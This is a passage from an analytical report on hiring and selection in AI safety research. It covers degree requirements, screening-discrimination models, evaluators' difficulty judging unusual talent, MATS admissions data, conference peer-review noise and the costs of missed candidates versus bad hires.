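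Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that, as he understood it, DeepMind didn't hire research scientists without PhDs and restricted research engineers' work more than other places did. Shah called the first part "basically true". The official requirement was a PhD or equivalent practical experience, but few people seem to have been hired on the basis of experience instead of a PhD.

Shah disagreed about the restrictions. He could name two research engineers in safety who were leading projects. He agreed that most project leaders had PhDs, but thought this was because people with PhDs are usually better at leading research. He expected that assigning roles purely on merit would produce the same pattern.

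Beth Barnes knew of engineers at DeepMind who had found it hard or annoying to lead projects because of their job title. She also knew of someone without a PhD who left Google Brain, another Google research group, partly because it was restrictive, and then led a team at a rival company. Her own bad experiences at DeepMind were ostensibly about not having a PhD, but she said a lack of research ability could also explain them. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, pointed out that two engineers leading projects didn't show that DeepMind was as open as other companies. OpenAI didn't officially separate engineers from scientists, while DeepMind had separate career ladders with different expectations. Shah still thought that scientists led projects mostly because they had more experience, and that a single role would produce similar results with the same people.

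This last claim could be tested on engineers without PhDs who move from DeepMind to a company with a single role. If Shah is right, they should lead projects about as often as they did before. If the career ladder was holding them back, they should start leading soon after they move. Barnes's example fits the second prediction, but it involves only one person, and people who leave because they feel held back may be unusually good. A better test would follow everyone on a team before and after their employer merged the roles.

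Even if Shah is right, a PhD may not be what makes people good at leading research, because universities may admit people who would have been good at it anyway. To find out, someone would need to compare people who did a PhD with people who had equally good PhD offers but went straight into research jobs, the same number of years later. Nobody seems to have done this. If the PhD graduates led better projects, the training probably helped. If they didn't, employers could have learned nearly as much from the offer alone, and the PhD mainly delayed the candidate. A participant in another online discussion guessed that five years as a research engineer taught research skills at least as well as most PhDs.

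An older DeepMind hiring post advertised research scientist and research engineer as separate positions on its alignment team. Farquhar and Shah now think of the work as one role and offer to adapt the team to the people they hire, though Google's official advertisement still offers places as either a research scientist or a software engineer. If the team has records of who led each project before and after the change, Shah could use them to check his prediction. The comparison would be hard to interpret, however, because coding agents arrived in the same years and may also have changed who can lead a project.

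### When employers drop the rule

Sigelman and colleagues studied how hiring changes after employers stop asking for degrees. They used 316 million online job advertisements to follow about 770,000 roles at large American firms, counting each occupation at each employer as one role. Between 2014 and 2023, firms dropped the degree requirement for about 27,000 of these roles. For 11,332 of those, online career histories showed whom the firm hired before and after the change, and the researchers compared these roles with similar ones at similar firms.

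In roles that dropped the degree requirement, the share of new hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points. But only about 3.6% of roles had dropped it. Multiplying the two figures puts the increase at about 0.13% of all hires, or 97,000 of the 77 million that American employers make in a year.

Firms varied widely around the average. Sigelman and colleagues classed 37% of them, including Walmart, Apple and General Motors, as having really changed, with hires of people without degrees up by 18% on average. Another 45%, including Amazon and Oracle, changed their advertisements but did not noticeably change their hiring. The remaining 18%, such as Nike and Uber, hired more people without degrees for a while and then returned to their old pattern. Technology firms were overrepresented among those that changed only their advertisements. Some firms in that group may have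 had little room to improve, because they had already been hiring somewhat more people without degrees than the others.

The people hired without degrees seem to have done well by one measure, retention. At the firms that really changed, 58% of them were still there after two years, compared with 48% of their colleagues with degrees. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they performed well. The new hires earned about 25% more than in their previous jobs and may have had fewer good offers elsewhere, which would give them reason to stay whatever the quality of their work.

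There are other reasons for caution. Many firms dropped their requirements when workers were scarce and might have hired more people without degrees then anyway, though the comparison with similar firms should remove some of that effect. People without degrees may also be less likely to post a career history online. And research is a harder case than the jobs where Sigelman and colleagues see the most room for change, such as construction manager and web developer, which many people already do without a degree.

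Their explanation for the small effect also applies to research. A hiring manager compares candidates with one another, and can go on preferring graduates after the company has stopped requiring a degree. The earlier example with 1,000 applicants shows how strong this preference can be even when the manager is rational. An applicant with a PhD has a 15% chance of being able, and an applicant without one has an 8% chance. Suppose the only other evidence is a short interview, and even an excellent interview multiplies the odds by only 1.5. An applicant without a PhD who interviews brilliantly then reaches about 11%, which is still below an applicant with a PhD whose interview was unremarkable, so the employer will go on hiring people with PhDs even though it has abolished the requirement. If the employer instead uses a test on which an excellent result multiplies the odds by ten, the same applicant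 reaches 46% and goes near the top of the list.

Dropping a degree requirement changes who gets hired only if the employer has other evidence strong enough to outweigh the degree. AI safety employers mostly have such evidence, but often not at the start of the process. According to UK AISI's *Careers*, applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews. Google DeepMind also screens CVs and notes before it interviews anybody. If reviewers rely on degrees at this stage, they can reject a self-taught applicant before the tests that would have helped, which is the problem Shah described in 2022.

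Anthropic's *Join the team* reports that many of the company's technical staff had no machine learning experience when they arrived. Evidence about who gets hired is better than evidence about what an advertisement asks for, but this doesn't show that the company hires people without degrees, because a physicist with a PhD from Princeton would also count. An employer that wants to know whether it really is open to people without degrees could compare their share among its applicants, interviewees and hires. If that share fell sharply at the CV stage, but those who got through passed the tests at the normal rate, this would suggest that reviewers are still applying a degree requirement.

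## Ability that evaluators cannot judge

A test can replace a degree only if somebody at the organisation can tell a good answer from a bad one. This is easy for Python programming and much harder for an unusual theory of how AI systems come to have goals. Ability is unassessable if a given evaluator cannot estimate it well with a reasonable amount of time and money, even with evidence from the candidate. Whether ability is assessable depends as much on the evaluator as on the candidate, so a person whom one employer finds easy to judge may baffle another.

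Suppose candidates of a certain kind give an evaluator everything it asks for. Let r be the highest correlation the evaluator can then reach between its estimates of their ability and their true ability. Their ability is unassessable for that evaluator if r stays low no matter how much it is willing to spend on each candidate. There is no natural cut-off for "low", because an employer who accepts one applicant in 20 needs a better estimate than one who accepts half.

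A low r doesn't mean low ability. If an evaluator can learn nothing about a group of candidates, its best guess for each is the group's average, and roughly half of them will be better than that. Candidates get the same rejection email whether the evaluator couldn't judge their ability or judged them not good enough.

Missing evidence is also a different problem, because the estimate improves as soon as the candidate supplies some. Ability that takes a lot of time to judge is harder to distinguish from ability that evaluators cannot judge. Applicant B, in the earlier example of Pandora's boxes, had the first kind, because an employer who spent the time would have learned everything about B. But if the examination took three years, hardly any employer would do it, and the distinction would stop mattering in practice.

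### Three hard cases

Whether a candidate's ability can be assessed depends on who is assessing it. Suppose a mathematician who has spent ten years on their own research programme applies, with a dozen papers, to a team that runs experiments on language models. Nobody on the team can follow the papers, and another week of reading wouldn't help much, but a specialist in the same area might know within an afternoon whether the mathematics is any good.

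The team could ask the specialist, but would then have to consider the cost and whether to trust the answer. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied peer review at the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research in the United States. Reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased about them, and on balance the benefit of their expertise was at least as large as the harm from their bias. So asking the specialist is probably sensible, but the specialist can vouch only for the mathematics. The team also needs to know whether the theory would make AI systems safer, and possibly neither the team nor the specialist can judge that.

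If a security expert spent those ten years defending a government's networks and isn't allowed to describe the work, the problem is mostly a missing signal, although it looks like the same problem on paper. An employer with good security staff could give the expert a practice network and learn a lot in a day. Even an employer with no security staff can see whether someone broke in. Judging a defender is harder, since a quiet year may mean that the defence was excellent or that nobody attacked. The expert's ability is unassessable only if the employer couldn't interpret the evidence even if they had it.

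A beginner with good research taste but no results has little to show evaluators, and what they can show is hard to judge. They can list ten experiments worth running, but a reader has to guess which of them would teach anybody something, and finding out could take months. Answers like these gave MATS some idea of which applicants mentors would rank, which is different from knowing who will do good research. Perhaps nobody can judge the beginner well now, but several people could in three years. That is one reason to consider funding newcomers for several years as a test.

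Of the three, the mathematician is the clearest case of ability that evaluators cannot judge, because the security expert mostly needs a chance to show their ability and the beginner mostly needs time.

### What a noisy signal does to able candidates

Evaluators may reject candidates they can't judge well almost every time, even if they have no prejudice against them. In *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, Cornell and Welch (1996) showed how this happens. In their model, employers have no preference between two groups of applicants, and everyone knows that the groups are equally able. But employers can judge one group better because its members share their cultural background. When an employer hires the best prospect from a large pool, that person is likely to come from the employer's own group. An unfamiliar research field would have the same effect if it made applicants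 harder to judge.

Suppose ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The evaluator's signal, measured on the same scale, correlates 0.7 with ability for familiar applicants and 0.3 for unfamiliar ones. If everything is normally distributed, the best estimate of an applicant's ability is

expected ability = correlation × signal

A signal of 2 therefore means an expected ability of 1.4 for a familiar applicant and only 0.6 for an unfamiliar one. The evaluator rightly discounts the noisier signal, which keeps nearly all estimates for unfamiliar applicants close to average. If the bar is an expected ability of 1, a familiar applicant needs a signal of at least 1.43, while an unfamiliar one needs at least 3.33, which almost nobody gets.

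| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of signal with ability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Applicants whose true ability is above the bar | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Applicants who pass | 7.7% | 0.04% |
| Applicants who pass and are truly above the bar | 5.0% | 0.02% |

Nearly a third of the able familiar applicants get in, compared with about one in 700 of the able unfamiliar ones. The employer has little reason to change its rule. If it accepted the 7.7% of unfamiliar applicants with the best signals, their average ability would be about 0.56, against 1.31 for the familiar applicants it already accepts.

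Applicants who are hard to read also become less likely to win a single top place as the pool grows, even if evaluators judge them no worse than before. With one applicant from each group, the more promising of the two is equally likely to come from either. With ten from each, the most promising applicant is a familiar one about 92% of the time, and with a hundred from each, more than 99.9% of the time.

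Evaluation costs also favor familiar applicants. Under Weitzman's rule for the Pandora's box problem, with a cost of 0.1 per evaluation, an employer stops searching once it finds someone with an expected ability of at least 0.49 among familiar applicants, or 0.04 among unfamiliar ones. An employer who could search only among familiar applicants would examine about four and hire someone with an expected ability of 0.90. If it could search only among unfamiliar applicants, it would examine about two and hire someone with an expected ability of 0.27, because each further evaluation would reveal too little to justify its cost. An employer with ten familiar applicants and some unfamiliar ones should start with the familiar ones, and has about a 0.2% chance of ever examining an unfamiliar one. For the two groups to have equal priority, examining an unfamiliar applicant would have to cost about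 one-fifteenth as much as examining a familiar one.

Uncertainty about a strange CV is therefore a reason to look at it sooner only when looking will settle the matter, as it would have for applicant C in the earlier example. If the reviewer will be nearly as uncertain after an hour of reading, the CV belongs further down the pile.

How much a noisy signal hurts a candidate depends on how selective the employer is. *Diversity in the Workplace* (Morgan and Várdy, 2006) models an employer who interviews candidates one at a time and hires anyone who seems likely enough to be able to do the job. Suppose half of all candidates can do it. An employer who insists on being 95% sure will hardly ever hire someone whose interview is hard to interpret, because such an interview can't move the employer's estimate far from 50%. For the same reason, an employer who accepts a 5% chance will hire nearly all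 of these candidates.

In the model, a candidate's interview signal is 1 if they can do the job and 0 if they can't, plus a random error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar candidates and 1 for unfamiliar ones, the strict employer hires 32% of the able familiar candidates it interviews and 0.7% of the able unfamiliar ones. The lenient employer turns away 16% of familiar candidates and 0.4% of unfamiliar ones.

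Morgan and Várdy found that employers become stricter when firing is expensive, and that unfamiliar candidates lose the most in jobs that need rare skills. They mention that Supreme Court justices, when asked why they had so few minority clerks, replied that they couldn't risk hiring even one who might not be a top performer. AI safety employers who have no supervision to spare are in a similar position. Fellowships end after some months without anyone having to be fired, which should make it easier to accept unfamiliar candidates, but a fellowship with places for 6% of its applicants has to be strict however little harm a bad choice does.

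Some evidence supports screening discrimination, but it comes from retail. *Discrimination in Hiring* (Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) studied 48,755 newly hired commission salespeople at a large American retailer. Within the same store, white, black and Hispanic managers were each more likely to hire people of their own race. If managers do this because they can judge those applicants better, their same-race hires should vary less in how much they sell, since fewer will sell much more or less than expected.

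The results depended on which groups were involved. Between black and Hispanic managers and workers, the sales of same-race hires varied less, which fits the model. Between white and Hispanic managers and workers, same-race hires sold more on average, which Benson and colleagues attribute to both better screening and people working better together. Between white and black managers and workers, the various kinds of discrimination seemed to cancel out. Managers therefore do seem to judge candidates from other groups less reliably, but this doesn't fully explain whom they hire. The study relied on sales figures, and research has no equally good measure of output.

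Attracting more applicants from unfamiliar backgrounds is an obvious but risky remedy. Fershtman and Pavan (2020), in *"Soft" Affirmative Action and Minority Recruitment*, show that policies meant to encourage minority hiring may backfire if employers judge minority candidates less accurately, even when those candidates are at least as qualified. Before advertising to physicists, an AI safety organisation should probably find someone who can assess them.

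### Why alignment may be especially exposed

Cornell and Welch expected this kind of discrimination to be most common and persistent where quality is important but hard to observe. There is a strong case that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is such a field. The argument has three premises, and it does not apply to an employer for whom any of them is false.

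People recognise success in AI safety research late. A malaria charity can count cases and learn within a year or two whether its programme works. Nobody can fully test a method for controlling AI systems much more capable than today's until those systems exist, and if the method then fails badly, there may be no second try. An employer may therefore wait a long time to learn which of its past hires did work that mattered, and until then it can't check whether its hiring process works.

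The second premise is that alignment experts don't agree on what counts as progress. If they did, late results would be less of a problem, because evaluators could rely on expert judgment in the meantime, as patients rely on surgeons to judge other surgeons. In *Bottlenecks and Solutions for the X-Risk Ecosystem*, a 2018 review based on more than 20 interviews, Berthet and Bramford noted that research on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival was hard to validate because it didn't fit into existing fields. Funding and hiring relied heavily on a network of trust instead, and talented newcomers were "systematically overlooked". They wrote that many small projects worth funding probably went without money, "but it's hard to tell which ones".

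The weak agreement at MATS between research-plan grades and mentors' ratings may be another sign of this, or the graders and mentors may have judged different things.

The third premise is that evaluators may lack the skill they are looking for. Board, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Sadzik (2026), in *Recruiting Talent*, give the example of Volkswagen, which struggled to copy Tesla's battery operations because it had trouble hiring engineers in fields it knew little about. In their model, talented people pass every employer's test, and an employer screens out each untalented applicant with probability p. If a share q of applicants is talented, then

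share of hires who are talented = q / (1 − (1 − q)p)

When 10% of applicants are talented and all of them pass the screening, an employer that screens out 90% of the untalented applicants ends up with 53% talented hires. Screening out only half of the untalented applicants lowers that to 18%, because untalented people who also passed take places that would have gone to talented ones.

The people an employer hires go on to choose later hires, so if talented staff are better at recognising talent, employers with good judgement keep it and the others don't catch up. Board and colleagues cite a finding that German universities which lost star professors under the Nazis made permanently weaker appointments afterwards. In their model, a weak firm could recover by paying higher wages, but this wouldn't be profitable. The point about profit is less convincing for a nonprofit, whose donors may be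 willing to pay for better people without expecting a return, though the nonprofit would still have to recognise those people when they applied.

When all three premises hold, money is of limited use. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* illustrates this with Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from the disease by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid any price for the farmer's knowledge, but he had no way to tell it from the claims of thousands of healers.

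*why is lw not about winning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Elon Musk has more capacity to solve alignment than Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, because Musk can hire a lot of alignment researchers. This assumes that Musk, or somebody he trusts, can tell which researchers are good.

### Christiano's qualities and Yudkowsky's geniuses

Christiano was already the standard example in 2018. A commenter called Eli asked Berthet and Bramford, in the discussion of their review, what skills senior staff needed and how anyone could assess "exceptionally good judgement". Eli would have traded huge amounts of the movement's resources for a second Christiano, but didn't know how to find one. Eli thought Christiano had qualities beyond knowledge of machine learning that let him think originally about AI safety, because about a hundred people with that knowledge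 finished PhDs every year. But Eli wrote, "I don't understand what those qualities are, or know how to assess them".

Eli worried that the field would select for what it could measure, such as technical skill and credentials, and slowly lose sight of the qualities it wanted. This is one evaluator's admission, and it doesn't prove that those qualities are impossible to assess. Many people had evidently noticed how good Christiano was, but they noticed it from his work, and an employer needs to recognize such ability in somebody who hasn't done the work yet.

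Berthet answered that a thinking-skills test might help as a first filter, since a low score would be a warning, but a high score would prove little. He thought it was hard to tell how consistent someone's judgement was without working with them for at least several months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, made a harsher version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He was responding partly to the idea of hiring famous geniuses from other fields. He argued that people with "nice legible accomplishments" usually earned them in fields with quick feedback on who is right, and may not do as well without it. They also chose a field where their talent would be visible, which may not be where it was most needed. He added that they probably lack whatever alignment research requires, because it is rare.

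Paying such people $5 million each would therefore not buy good alignment research. They couldn't tell good work from bad, and neither could funders "without me standing over their shoulders evaluating everything". He said the whole field lacked a "recognition function" for real progress, so a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He conceded that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading, have better odds than a random person.

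Yudkowsky's test of a core alignment researcher was whether someone could have written his list from scratch, without prompting. As far as he knew, nobody had. The test is demanding and works only once, since anyone who writes a similar list now may have read his. It can also miss someone who knew all of it but couldn't write it down clearly, a case this report calls a missing signal. Yudkowsky allowed that such a person might exist, though he wasn't hopeful.

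He saw more hope in promising large payments for good work once it is done, separately from grants to people who might do some. This helps when success becomes clear only later, because a funder no longer has to predict it. But someone still has to decide what was good, and a prize committee that can't recognise progress in a proposal may not recognise it in a finished paper either, unless events have made it obvious by then.

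An outsider also can't easily check whether Yudkowsky is a good judge. If most people in the field can't recognise real progress, they can't tell whether he can either. He also says that some of his analysis is bound to be mistaken. A researcher he dismisses may be weak, or may be doing good work he can't appreciate. The argument is a reason to doubt evaluators in general, but it is very little help in choosing between them.

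### What other fields manage

Companies often hire experts whose work they don't understand, so an argument that this is impossible must contain a mistake. A restaurant owner can find a decent lawyer without knowing any law, largely because lawyers have to pass an exam, other lawyers can spot bad work, and most of the contracts a restaurant needs are much like everyone else's.

In other cases the result is easy to check even though the work is hard. People could see that Apollo 11 had landed on the Moon without understanding rockets, and a modern Louis XV could ask for a clinical trial without learning any immunology. Louis XV himself had no accepted way to test a treatment. Alignment has few accepted tests of this kind, so the success of hiring in other fields is only mildly reassuring. These examples do suggest that better ways of testing safety methods would improve hiring too, even if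 nobody got better at interviewing.

A participant in the 2018 discussion, who had screened candidates in financial trading and AI research, denied that AI safety was unusual. The participant said screening involved a lot of guesswork in both industries and was if anything easier in AI, because evaluators can read a candidate's work, whereas in many industries that work is confidential. The participant had noticed only two special requirements for safety work close to machine learning. Researchers often have to turn vague, messy intuitions into a precise problem before they can start, and they have to be their own harshest critics. Both seemed fairly easy to judge from someone's past work and a conversation.

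Eli accepted that this person could probably do it, but said that building a system to do it for large numbers of people was a different question. If they are both right, the ability can be assessed, but few people can do the reading, so the field's problem is again a shortage of trusted evaluators. This approach is also less useful for assessing beginners, who have no past work to read.

Another participant thought the two were discussing different standards, because ordinary hiring can find good researchers, but Eli wanted the sort of person who starts a new subfield. Even a decent test can miss people at that level. Suppose 2,000 people apply and the evaluator's scores correlate 0.5 with ability, which is about the best that research on hiring suggests. The most able applicant would be expected to score only about 1.7 standard deviations above average. If there are places for 5.7% of applicants,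 as at MATS in summer 2026, that person has a 56% chance of getting in.

Someone also proposed a test in which recruits would read some open problems and write one-paragraph solutions. The evaluator would then check whether any of the solutions matched trusted experts' ideas that the recruits had never heard of. This works even for an evaluator who couldn't have solved the problems, but it rewards people who think like the existing experts. Somebody with a better idea than theirs, the kind of person Eli was looking for, would get no credit unless the evaluator could see that it was better.

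The strongest reply, at least for most of today's jobs, is that empirical safety work has quick feedback. If a researcher says that a monitoring system catches AI agents that sabotage code, colleagues can spend a week trying to get sabotage past it. If the system misses most of it, everyone can see that, whatever they believe about the long-term future of AI. An employer can learn from a few such projects whether someone designs careful experiments and notices their own mistakes. About three quarters of applicants to MATS's summer 2026 round chose the Empirical track, so the reply applies to a large part of the field's recruiting.

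Yudkowsky would answer that people pick these problems because they can appear to succeed at them. A monitor that works on current models may fail on a much more capable one, and a week of testing doesn't show whether it will. That seems a fair criticism of using the feedback to decide what research matters most, but it is a weaker one of using it to choose staff, since a person who can't run a sound experiment on today's models is unlikely to do better on more capable ones.

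The argument that evaluators cannot judge some candidates' ability is therefore strong for people whose main contribution would be a new direction, particularly in theory, and fairly weak for people who would mostly build and test things. To find out how far it applies to the cases in between, employers could ask researchers who disagree about what matters, such as two from mathematical theory and two from an experimental team, to rate the same anonymous proposals independently. If all four broadly agreed, the field's lack of consensus would matter less for hiring than the argument assumes. If the raters agreed only with the colleague from their own side, a rejection might depend mostly on who read the application, and a mathematician rejected by an experimental team would have good reason to apply elsewhere.

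## Whether missed candidates matter more than bad hires

Employers also reject many good applicants whose work they understand perfectly well, because every score depends partly on luck.

### How many strong applicants a decent score misses

Suppose 1,000 people apply and the employer's score correlates 0.5 with ability, which is roughly the best that the evidence from MATS and from ordinary jobs suggests. If scores and ability are normally distributed, an employer who accepts the top 50 scorers gets about 12 of the 50 strongest applicants. Choosing 50 at random would get two or three.

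| Correlation of score with ability | Strongest 50 found among the top 50 scorers | Strongest 50 found among the top 200 scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 2–3 | 10 |
| 0.35 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.50 | 12 | 29 |
| 0.80 | 25 | 44 |

The last column applies to an employer who uses the score to choose 200 people for closer assessment. At a correlation of 0.5, those 200 include 29 of the 50 strongest candidates. The other 21 are rejected before anyone interviews them, so even a perfect final stage can't select them.

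Most of the 38 people accepted in place of the missed candidates are not bad hires. On average, they are about 0.7 standard deviations above the typical applicant in ability, while the 38 missed candidates are about 2.0 above. Only about six of the 50 people accepted would be below the pool's average.

### Why employers rarely count them

To count false negatives, an employer would have to watch rejected people do the job. Research funders have the same problem. Wang (2026) points out in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that funders score every application but usually see results only from the ones they fund. Even when a funder supports some applications that scored below its usual cutoff, it rarely picks them at random, so they may be better than the others below the cutoff.

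*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports a check by a student group at Yale on admissions to its selective introductory fellowship on effective altruism. The organisers became suspicious of their scores when a few people who had barely got in became extremely involved. They compared interview scores with later involvement in four cohorts and found no correlation above 0.10. But the cohorts were so small that the 95% interval for one of them ran from −0.67 to 0.66, and in some terms the group had turned away most of the low scorers.

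A commenter suggested following up everyone who had applied. The organisers knew of only about three rejected people who had ever become involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. This may not show that the interviews worked, because the fellowship itself draws people in and a rejection may put them off. Rejected applicants could have been just as promising and still have drifted away. The organisers stopped recommending selectiveness to other groups that had room for more fellows, and that autumn they admitted everyone they interviewed. This should give them a better test of whether interviews predict involvement in a student group, though not of whether they predict research ability.

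### Exceptions and second attempts at MATS

MATS has partial evidence from summer 2026, when it advanced a few applicants whose composite scores alone would not have qualified them. Its *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked five of the 14 applicants advanced for excellent coding scores, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who advanced the regular way. MATS concludes that the exceptions added clear value.

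The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 14 exceptions had an average composite score of 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 average for everyone on the Empirical track who reached the mentors, so it isn't obvious why they needed an exception. The 14 regular entrants averaged 0.06, which is so low that some of their scores may have been missing. Mentors ranked 19% of all Empirical applicants at that stage, which is a fairer benchmark. They ranked five of the 14 exceptions, or 36%, but the 95% interval runs from 16% to 61%, so the underlying rate could easily be the same. Being ranked also shows only that a mentor wanted the person. Among earlier fellows, those with higher coding scores did not tend to get better ratings from mentors.

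MATS also advanced a larger group of 118 people with lowish composites because a language model had recommended them for particular streams, and mentors ranked 13 of them, or 11%. The gate excluded another 892 Empirical applicants. If mentors would have ranked 11% of those too, they missed about 98 people, compared with the 147 they did rank. That estimate is probably far too high, since the 892 had lower scores and no recommendation, but even 3% would be about 27 people.

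Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process, had trained 23 of the applicants. Nine passed the gate, and mentors ranked five of them. Fourteen failed it, and mentors ranked eight, nearly the same share. MATS says the composite correctly identified the 14 as below the bar, but this only means that they had low composite scores. Most of the eight probably got in through Nanda's process, and he had seen them work. He may have known something the score missed, or he may have favored people because he had trained them. Later ratings of the eight would help settle which, but MATS did not have those yet when it wrote the analysis.

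People who had applied before also did better. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 newcomers. Of the 188 people mentors ranked, 86 had applied in an earlier round, and presumably most of those 86 had been turned down.

MATS attributes most of the gap to the early gates, but its own counts don't really support that. Among Empirical applicants who reached the mentors, 25.9% of returning applicants were ranked, compared with 14.6% of the others. Returning applicants were therefore still 1.8 times as likely to be ranked, compared with 2.4 times in the whole pool. Their composite scores were barely higher (2.51 against 2.44), so mentors evidently saw something in them that the composite didn't measure.

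MATS doesn't know whether these people were false negatives the first time, because its form records only whether someone has applied before, not when they applied or how far they got. To find out whether they had improved or were good enough the first time, MATS could look up each returning applicant's old application and have reviewers score it alongside the new one without knowing which was which.

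### Two committees, one paper

Machine learning conferences have tested selection more directly by having two committees judge the same papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, did this with about a tenth of its submissions in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. Each committee accepted about 44 papers, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

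The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had decided at random. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, and a rejected paper had a 15% chance of acceptance on a second try. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions, so hiring panels may be too reassured when their members agree about a candidate.

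The committees agreed less when they were more selective. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks and other special attention, about 3% of the total, and only three papers were on both lists. MATS accepted 5.7% of its applicants in summer 2026, which is closer to that 3% than to the conference's usual acceptance rate of about a quarter. The comparison is imperfect because employers can interview candidates. But several experts had read each of these papers in full, which is more attention than most applications get.

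Disagreement between two committees doesn't show which one was wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often people had cited the 2014 papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones, though range restriction could account for part of the difference. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

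This noise also affects applications, because employers count papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) fits a model to first-round ratings at ICLR, another leading conference. In its simulations, a paper in the top tenth by quality had a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023 and a one in four chance in the 2027 round, whose reviews came out this autumn. Submissions had more than doubled in a year. The conference had fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale, and in the model those two changes account for most of the latest decline in reliability. Employers who respond to a surge in applications by reading each one faster may be losing accuracy in the same way.

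Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates that two committees would disagree about 20 to 25% of ICLR papers and finds no reliable trend from 2017 to 2025. This is compatible with the worsening that Arbuzov and colleagues report, since Huang used final scores, given after reviewers had seen each other's opinions, and Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend in those. Both results come from models, and nobody observes a paper's true quality. Either way, a junior researcher with one good paper and no acceptance may just have been unlucky.

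### Just below the line

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) follows rejected grant applicants instead of rejected papers. It compares 561 junior scientists who narrowly won the standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth about $1.3 million over five years, with 623 who narrowly missed it. Before the decision, the two groups were indistinguishable on all 11 characteristics measured, including publications, citations and institution.

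Applicants who narrowly missed and stayed in the NIH system did slightly better than the winners. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, against 13.3% for the winners. But one near miss also raised the chance of disappearing from the system for good by about 12.6 percentage points. If the weaker applicants left, the rest would look better on average without anyone having improved. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this by removing winners with few successful papers until the same share of each group was left, and the gap remained.

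The near-miss applicants' advantage may still be a selection effect. When other researchers repeated the comparison across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, near-miss applicants who applied again had more citations than narrow winners who did. The difference vanished once the comparison included people who never reapplied, probably because rejected scientists mostly try again when their work is going well. So rejection probably doesn't make anyone a better researcher, but in each of these studies, applicants just above and below the funding cutoff were about equally good.

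A US stimulus law briefly let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that fell below its usual funding cutoff, alongside 458 above it. According to Wang's 2026 paper, the two groups had a similar citation impact per dollar. Funding decisions can also depend on who reviews the applications. In an Australian study that redrew the reviewers many times, 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have been rejected, and only 9% of all applications were funded every time.

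Someone who champions a rejected candidate can still be wrong. Wang ranked 10,625 rejected ICLR submissions in different ways and checked their later citations. Choosing those with the best average scores worked better than a lottery, but choosing those with a single unusually enthusiastic reviewer worked only about as well as one. An employer with a few extra places should probably offer them to the next candidates on its list before letting each interviewer rescue a favourite.

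### When the choice between errors is real

When the number of places is fixed, missed candidates and bad hires rise and fall together, so an employer can't reduce one by accepting more of the other. That trade is possible if the employer can leave a post empty, add a place, or let more people through a screening stage.

Let B be the benefit of hiring someone who does the work well, C the loss from hiring someone who does it badly, and p the chance that a candidate is good, with an empty post counting as zero. Hiring is worthwhile on average if pB > (1 − p)C, or

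p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of a good hire is five times the harm of a bad one, the employer should accept anyone with a better than one in six chance of being a good hire. If the harm is five times the benefit, that chance should be better than five in six. People who disagree about which error is worse mostly disagree about the size of the benefit and the harm.

The bar can be much lower at a screening stage than for a hiring decision, because letting the wrong person through takes up only the time of the next stage. If a good hire is worth 1,000 hours of staff time and a closer look takes three, anyone with more than a 0.3% chance of becoming that hire is worth a closer look, as long as someone has three hours available.

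### The case for fearing missed candidates

One argument that missed candidates matter more than bad hires is that the pool of strong candidates is small. A bank that turns down a good analyst will soon find another, but an organisation that needs somebody who understands AI safety may not. An Open Philanthropy staff member reported that in the team's hiring rounds, it often seemed that the team would have hired nobody without the top one to three candidates. Some rounds did end without a hire. If strong candidates are that scarce, missing one can leave a post empty for a year.

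The same report can also be read as a sign that the bar was too high, and its author suspected that it had been, somewhat. If scores correlate 0.5 with ability, the top scorer among 1,000 applicants has an expected ability about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the fourth about 1.3. An employer who would gladly hire the first but would rather hire nobody than the fourth is relying on a fairly small difference. To justify this, the employer would need much better information than most employers have, or a job so demanding that the difference matters a lot.

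Missing strong candidates might matter a great deal if the best researchers do far more valuable work than ordinary ones. If the value of someone's work doubles with each standard deviation of ability, the 50 people accepted in the example above would produce about 57% of what the 50 strongest would have. If it rises tenfold, they would produce about 42%. The loss is large in both cases, and it grows as the value of work rises more steeply with ability.

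We can only guess how much researchers differ in the value of their work. Effective altruism leaders saw a modest gap between their first and second choices for junior posts, which doesn't suggest a field of rare geniuses. But the argument that missed candidates matter more than bad hires is about people who never became finalists.

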